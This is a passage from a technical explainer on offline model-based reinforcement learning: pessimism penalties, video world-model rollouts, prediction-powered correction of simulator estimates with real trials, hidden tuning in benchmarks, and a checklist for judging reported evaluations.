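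The evidence is weaker that NEUBAY works because it drops pessimism or adapts to the world. Adding a small penalty left the D4RL average almost unchanged, at 80.4. An agent without memory scored 75.8 on D4RL and did slightly better than NEUBAY on the NeoRL logs, 66.8 against 64.7. Memory was essential only in the mazes. Rollout length made a much larger difference than either the penalty or memory.

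On some logs, a penalty nearly doubled NEUBAY's score, from 54.2 to 105.8 on the mediocre Hopper log and from 24.5 to 48.2 on the random one, but each log needed a different λ. Ni and colleagues also tuned two other settings for each log using the policy's true performance, which an analyst with only a log can't measure.

An agent can adapt only to worlds that its ensemble contains. In the drug example with unrecorded severity, all 100 networks would predict that the drug lowers survival, so the agent would have no reason to try it.

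Some methods allow a degree of pessimism between the average and the worst case. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* keeps only the networks that predict the lowest next-step values and gives the lowest of these the most weight. If five networks predict 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, the worst case is 40 and the average is 60. Keeping the lowest three gives about 44 with one choice of weights, and changing how many networks are kept raises or lowers the result.

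### Restarts and discounts in video models

Errors in a video model can accumulate before the robot reaches the part of the task that matters. WoVR, which also refits its model during training, therefore starts some rollouts from recorded frames near decisive moments, especially moments where the current policy failed. Suppose a grasp happens after 200 frames and the model generates eight frames at a time. A rollout from the beginning needs 25 segments to reach the grasp, and one that starts 16 frames before it needs two. If each segment has a 2% chance of a serious error, the chance of an error before the grasp falls from 40% to 4%.

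Restarting gives the policy better practice at the grasp, but these rollouts can't show whether the policy would have reached that point by itself. Restarting also requires recordings of the situations that matter, including failures.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues tested the whole method on two real robot arms, with 90 trials per policy on each. On one arm, success rose from 51% to 80%, while WMPO, which trains in a fixed video model, reached 64%. On the other, success rose from 16% to 29%, while WMPO reached 19%. This 10-point gap between the two methods could be due to chance.

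HaWMPO keeps the model fixed and gives less reward for segments that look unreliable. To train its detector, Chen, Liu and colleagues generate video from recorded actions and compare it with what the camera saw, using image features, depth, motion and image quality. The detector learns to predict the resulting score, H, from the generated segment, its actions, the image just before it and the first image of the rollout. H runs from 0 for a reliable segment to 1 for a very unreliable one, and the reward R becomes

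$$\hat R=(1-\alpha H)\,R$$

With α = 0.3 and H = 0.8, a success earns 0.76 instead of 1. The detector learns from real outcomes, so unlike ensemble disagreement, it can catch mistakes that several models share. On 50 human-labeled segments, it scored a distorted segment higher than a sound one 94% of the time. Image quality alone did so 31% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The discount can reduce the reward for a success that the model invented, but it can't correct an invented failure, because a failure earns zero whatever H is. HaWMPO also normalizes rewards within each group of rollouts by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If only one rollout in a group succeeds, multiplying its reward by 0.76 changes nothing after this step. The discount therefore matters only when several rollouts in a group succeed and some look more reliable than others.

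In the LIBERO simulator, the discount raised success from 69.2% to 77.2% on one group of tasks and from 49.6% to 52.2% on a second, but lowered it from 64.0% to 61.6% on a third. Raising α from 0.3 to 1 increased success on the third group to 66.2%, slightly better than without the discount. Like λ, α has to be tuned, and here the tuning used true success rates.

### Two faults and their remedies

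Neither model error nor truncation can be the only cause of failure, because short rollouts failed with exact dynamics and full-length rollouts failed with MOPO's ordinary ensemble. ADM-v2 got good results with full-length rollouts by combining a model that drifts less with a penalty.

An analyst can sometimes distinguish bootstrapping errors from model error without real trials. If rewards never exceed 10 and γ = 0.99, no policy can have a true value above 1,000 in either the model or the real environment, so a higher learned value is a bootstrapping error. If the learned values are possible but rewards in the rollouts are much higher than in the log, model error is a more likely cause. Full-length rollouts used only to evaluate a policy don't bootstrap, so edge-of-reach states can't directly distort the estimate, although they may have caused training to produce a bad policy.

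The choice of remedy depends on the data and on how the policy will be used. If the model is accurate for only a few steps, value pessimism addresses the more serious fault. Long rollouts with little or no penalty suit logs of varied or poor behavior, because imitating that behavior gains little and the model was trained on many situations. With narrow data from a competent policy, a penalty is usually the safer starting point, as results on the mediocre Hopper log suggest, though a penalty didn't help in the mazes. COMBO did best when the new task differed from the logged one. ROMBRL has the best evidence for use in conditions noisier than those in the log. Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated robots.

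Adapting during use works only if mistakes do little harm and their results arrive in time to learn from them. A website can show a few visitors poor recommendations and then adjust. In the sepsis records, the only reward comes at the end of the stay, when it is too late to change that patient's treatment. Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalty where safety is critical.

Maximizing an average can also be the wrong goal, even for an agent that doesn't experiment. Suppose a treatment adds 5 points in 90 of 100 possible worlds and subtracts 40 points in the other ten. On average it adds half a point, so it scores higher than no treatment under NEUBAY's objective. A hospital could reasonably refuse to use it, because if the hospital is in one of those ten worlds, every patient who gets the treatment is worse off.

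## Checking and correcting model estimates with real trials

Penalties and their alternatives make a policy less likely to exploit its model, but only real trials can show how good the policy is. Real trials are expensive, so evaluators want to learn as much as possible from each one. They can run the policy from the same starting conditions in the real world and in the model. The differences between the outcomes measure the model's error, and a few dozen of them can correct an estimate based on thousands of other simulated runs.

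### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published the general method in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. Take n paired trials with real outcomes $Y_i$ and simulated outcomes $f_i$, and N further runs in simulation only, with outcomes $f_j$. The corrected estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i)$$

The first term is the average simulated outcome. The second term, the rectifier, is the average difference between real and simulated outcomes on the paired trials.

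Suppose a robot policy succeeds in 80% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, the robot succeeds 31 times and the simulation 38 times. Only the simulation succeeds in eight of these trials, and only the robot in one. The mean difference is (31 − 38)/50, or −14 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 66%.

The variance of the 50 differences is 9/50 − 0.14², or 0.16. The variance of the simulated outcomes is 0.8 × 0.2, which is also 0.16. The standard error is therefore √(0.16/50 + 0.16/1,000), or about 5.8 points. The 50 real trials alone give an estimate of 62% with a standard error of 6.9 points, and matching 5.8 points would take about 70 real trials. Even an unlimited number of simulated runs would only reduce the standard error from 5.8 to 5.7 points.

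The same estimate also equals 62% + (80% − 76%). In simulation, the policy succeeded in 76% of the paired trials and 80% of the other runs, which suggests the paired conditions were slightly harder than average. Adding the 4-point difference adjusts for that, and any constant bias in the simulation cancels. But this works only if the paired conditions are a random sample of the conditions in the larger set. If the evaluator chose unusually cluttered scenes for the real robot, the 1,000 simulated runs need the same share of clutter.

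How much the simulation helps depends on how well it predicts individual outcomes. If its successes were unrelated to the robot's, the two would disagree on about 21 of the 50 trials. The totals (31 and 38) and the estimate (66%) would stay the same, but the standard error would be 9.0 points, larger than without the simulation.

A common refinement multiplies every simulated outcome by a number β. The best value here is about 0.7, which gives an estimate of 64.8% with a standard error of 5.5 points. With unlimited simulation and the best β, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from real trials alone, where ρ is the correlation between paired real and simulated outcomes. If the outcomes are uncorrelated, the best β is zero. But the evaluator has to estimate β from the paired trials, and that estimate can be poor when there are few trials.

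### Trials saved on a real robot

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a robot arm that picks up objects. They tested two policies on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items. One policy had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose policy that they trained further on seven objects. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and repeated the trials in a physics simulator. They gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for a grasp without a correct placement.

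They drew 60 paired trials at random, computed a 90% confidence interval, and counted how many real trials would have given an equally narrow interval without simulation. They repeated this 100 times.

| Policy | Correlation of paired scores | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four object positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
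| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

Based on the variances alone, the savings in the first two rows could be up to 48% and 35%. The actual savings were smaller, probably because Badithela and colleagues used intervals with a guarantee that holds for small samples, which requires more extra trials when the estimate is corrected.

In the third row, the average scores were close, at 0.98 on the robot and 0.93 in simulation. But π0 rarely failed at these positions, and the simulation couldn't predict the few failures. An accurate average is therefore no evidence that a simulation will reduce the number of real trials needed.

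To make paired scores agree better, Badithela and colleagues gave the policy the same random seed in simulation and reality, and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions for each real run. Neither step requires more real trials.

The study's weakest point is the source of its extra simulated objects. Badithela and colleagues selected 3D models from a public library to resemble the real objects. π0 scored 0.82 on simulated copies of the real objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The correction therefore lowers the estimate by 0.05, on the assumption that the real objects were easier than average. If the library objects are instead harder than those the robot will handle, the corrected estimate is too low and the guarantee no longer applies.

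### Corrections from logged data

Hospitals can't run paired trials of an untested sepsis policy. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, use reweighted logged runs in place of real trials. Their method for a policy's overall value, DR-PPI, has four steps:

1. Fit a generative model to half of the logged runs.
2. Simulate the target policy in it and average the returns.
3. For each run in the other half, multiply the real return by its importance weight, then subtract the average simulated return from the same starting state.
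4. Add the mean of these differences to the simulated average. Repeat with the halves swapped and average the two results.

Splitting the log matters because the model would look more accurate than it is if the same runs were used to fit and correct it. A second method, CP-Gen, gives an interval for a particular starting state, such as one stage of a patient's disease.

Mandyam and colleagues compared 95% intervals on three simulators and on hospital records of potassium treatment. The table shows the interval widths, and for importance sampling it lists the narrower of two versions.

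| | True value | Model's estimate | Importance sampling | Simulated runs counted as real | DR-PPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −429 | −101 | 1,930 | 50 (missed) | 1,918 |
| Sepsis simulator | −0.56 | −0.40 | 1.48 | 0.007 (missed) | 1.19 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,976 | 1,424 | 272 | 142 (missed) | 282 |
| Potassium treatment | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.09 | 0.007 (missed) | 1.19 |

Adding simulated runs to the log as if they were real produced very narrow intervals that missed the true value every time. Over 25 or 50 repetitions, DR-PPI's intervals contained the true value 96% to 98% of the time, and CP-Gen's 92% to 98% of the time. With so few repetitions, those rates are consistent with the intended 95%.

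The intervals are reliable but wide. DR-PPI clearly improved on importance sampling only in the sepsis simulator, where its interval was still about twice as wide as the value it estimated. According to Mandyam and colleagues, simulation helps when outcomes are random and the model is good. They suggest computing both intervals and using the narrower one, but choosing after seeing both can lower coverage below 95%.

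The method also needs accurate probabilities for the logged actions. In the inventory simulator, each of 11 actions had a true probability of 0.09. When Mandyam and colleagues shifted ten of these probabilities by 0.02, DR-PPI's coverage fell from 96% to 82%. Estimates of doctors' treatment probabilities could easily be off by that much. *PERRY* uses no real trials, so it doesn't report whether the method reduces the number needed.

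### Limits on savings when choosing a policy

An evaluator looking for the best of several candidates can also use an easily obtained prediction, or proxy, to reduce noise in each real trial. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026) show in *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* that the number of trials needed is then proportional to 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the real result. A correlation of 0.3 saves at most 9% of trials, 0.6 saves 36% and 0.9 saves 81%.

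The proxy only needs to predict which individual trials of a candidate will go better or worse than usual. It doesn't have to rank the candidates correctly, because the evaluator subtracts each candidate's average proxy score. Proxy runs take few resources, so the evaluator can do many beforehand to establish that average. In one test, the proxy saved trials even though its average scores put eight candidates in exactly the reverse order.

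The evaluator doesn't know the correlation in advance, and one who overestimates it will stop before running enough trials to choose reliably between the candidates. Ma, Qin and colleagues' algorithm therefore starts with a calibration stage. With eight candidates and a 5% error rate, this stage takes 460 real trials per candidate even at the loosest setting they tested. In that test, using the proxy increased the total number of trials at low correlations and began to reduce it at a correlation of about 0.4. In a replay of car-loan pricing data, the best proxy cut the number of trials by 61%. Hundreds of trials per candidate are practical for a lender or a website, but usually not for a robotics laboratory.

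Ma and Zhao, who recommend testing candidates that a model has selected, also prove that if the candidates on a fixed list share no structure, predictions can't reduce the number of real evaluations needed to establish which is best. Each candidate needs its own real evidence. This is consistent with the savings from a proxy, since that method still tests every candidate and only reduces the noise in each test.

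Proving that a choice is good can also take far more evaluations than finding it. In one of Ma and Zhao's tasks, finding a good recommendation took 340 evaluations, while certifying that a choice was within 5% of the best took about 480,000. RAVEL's paired audits, which certified few policies, had a similar problem.

Predictions save many more real evaluations when the goal is to find any candidate above a fixed standard and new candidates are easy to generate. Ma and Zhao searched for neural network designs in the top 1%, which takes about 100 evaluations per success with random testing. They used a model to pick the most promising of every 100 designs and tested only that one. About one pick in four met the standard, so each success took about four evaluations, 25 times fewer than with random testing. Counting the 320 evaluations used to train and audit the model, the reduction was 14-fold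 over 100 successes. A search that learned from its own results would be a tougher comparison than random testing.

Training a policy in a model also generates candidates easily, but these results don't apply directly to that training. Ma and Zhao's guarantees cover choosing among finished policies by their real returns. Certifying a single step of policy improvement is still an open problem, because an error in one decision affects the decisions that follow.

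### Why corrections expire

A correction is based on one model's error on one policy. Further training changes which states the policy visits, and so changes the error. In the earlier drug-dose example, the model overestimates the value of a dose of 0.5 by 1.25 points. If an analyst subtracts that measured error from later predictions and continues training until the dose reaches 2, the corrected estimate is 68.75, while the true value is 50.

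Refitting the model also makes a correction out of date, even if the method and the amount of data stay the same. Ma and Zhao trained two models by the same recipe. On randomly chosen candidates, the first badly overrated 24.7% and the second 25.2%. When each model was used to select the highest-rated of 1,000 candidates, the first never badly overrated the selected candidate and the second always did, so checking one model's selections would not have shown how reliable the other's were.

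Renewing an audit takes as many evaluations as the original. Ma and Zhao used 120 evaluations to certify a minimum quality for the designs a model picked, then changed the data on which those designs had to perform. They ran 24 new audits of 120 evaluations each, and all the guarantees held. This is practical for a program that can run overnight, but a robotics team that refits its model every week might spend most of its time on audits.

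The optimizer's curse applies to corrected estimates too, so a policy chosen for having the highest estimate needs new trials even when neither the model nor the policies have changed. If ten policies are equally good and their estimates have independent standard errors of 5.8 points, the highest estimate is about 9 points too high on average. New trials of the chosen policy give an unbiased estimate, provided they weren't used to choose it. Those trials also have to stay out of the model's training data until the evaluation is finished.

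### Tuning and its hidden trials

Researchers often tune penalty size and rollout length by running the trained policies in the real environment, or in the simulator that stands in for it. Offline learning is meant to avoid this interaction, and published scores rarely reflect how much of it was used.

Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, propose reporting how scores depend on the number of real runs used for tuning. They distinguish four situations: a team may have to deploy a single policy untested, or may be able to test several before deployment, choose among several during use, or continue training one on new data. Most published results implicitly belong to the second situation, with no stated limit on testing.

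Their procedure requires each method to use one fixed range of settings for all tasks. They train 20 policies with settings from that range, then repeatedly take eight of the 20 and simulate tuning by testing one policy for one run at a time. After each run, they record the true average return of the policy that looks best so far.

No method did well on all nine datasets that Jackson and colleagues tested. On tasks outside locomotion, the model-based methods MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth of ten methods and never beat simple imitation, regardless of how many runs were used for tuning. Their poor results may be partly due to how they train policies. When the researchers combined MOPO's dynamics model with a newer training method, the combination beat the earlier model-based methods on six of the nine datasets.

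They also found that a few more test runs can lead to a worse choice of policy. This can happen when some policies have a lower average return than others but a higher best return. Suppose one policy returns 70 every time, and four others return 100 in 40% of runs and 40 in the rest, for an average of 64. After one run each, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the four looks better than the first.

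Model-based methods often rely on the real environment in another way. Jackson and colleagues point out that earlier implementations, and their own, copy the rule for ending a run from the test environment instead of learning it. An analyst who has only logged data may not have that rule.

### Tuning without real trials

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, try to do without real trials altogether. Their method, SOReL, trains an ensemble and looks for settings that make the sum of the model's average squared error and the variance between its members small, with the two terms about equal. If the error is much larger than the variance, the ensemble is overconfident. SOReL then chooses the policy-training settings with the highest predicted return, using the median over rollouts in different members.

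An experiment compared SOReL's predictions with those of fitted Q-evaluation on logs of different sizes. On HalfCheetah, the average error was 120 for SOReL and 470 for fitted Q-evaluation, counting only the logs on which the ensemble passed the calibration check. On Hopper, the errors were 70 and 550. With little data, SOReL tended to underestimate returns, which is safer than overestimating them.

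Fellows and colleagues collected the logs for this test themselves and made sure they covered a wide range of behavior. The test therefore doesn't show how accurate SOReL's estimates would be with a narrow log. With such a log, the calibration check could miss errors in states that only the new policy visits, and choosing settings by predicted return could favor policies whose returns the model overestimates.

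A related method, TOReL, uses the same predictions to tune other offline algorithms without estimating their exact returns. Predicted and real returns had a strong, statistically significant correlation in 18 of 28 tuning tasks. On five standard logs, the settings TOReL chose did at least as well as those chosen by fitted Q-evaluation and three other estimators. Matching its results by tuning in the simulator took between 5,000 and 36,000 extra samples on four of the logs. Fellows and colleagues didn't repeat the training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

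Offline tuning of this kind is a reasonable way to narrow down the settings. But the correlation was weak or uncertain in ten of the 28 tasks, and an analyst with only logged data can't tell whether a new task has the same problem. The final policy still needs real trials before anyone relies on its predicted value.

### A checklist for reported evaluations

- Does the log contain the actions the policy would take, in similar states, and could an unrecorded cause have influenced both actions and outcomes?
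- How many policies, settings and saved versions did the researchers choose from?
- Did they run real trials of the final policy, after all training and selection had ended?
- Did they keep those trials out of the model's training data?
- Do the simulated runs and the real trials have the same mix of starting conditions?
- Does the margin of error reflect the limited number of real trials or logged runs, or only the number of rollouts?
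- Can the evaluation tell apart the policies that someone would seriously consider deploying, or only good ones from bad ones?
- If a person or a program judged success, how often was that judge wrong?
- How many runs in the real environment or test simulator went into tuning, and did the model get any rules from it?
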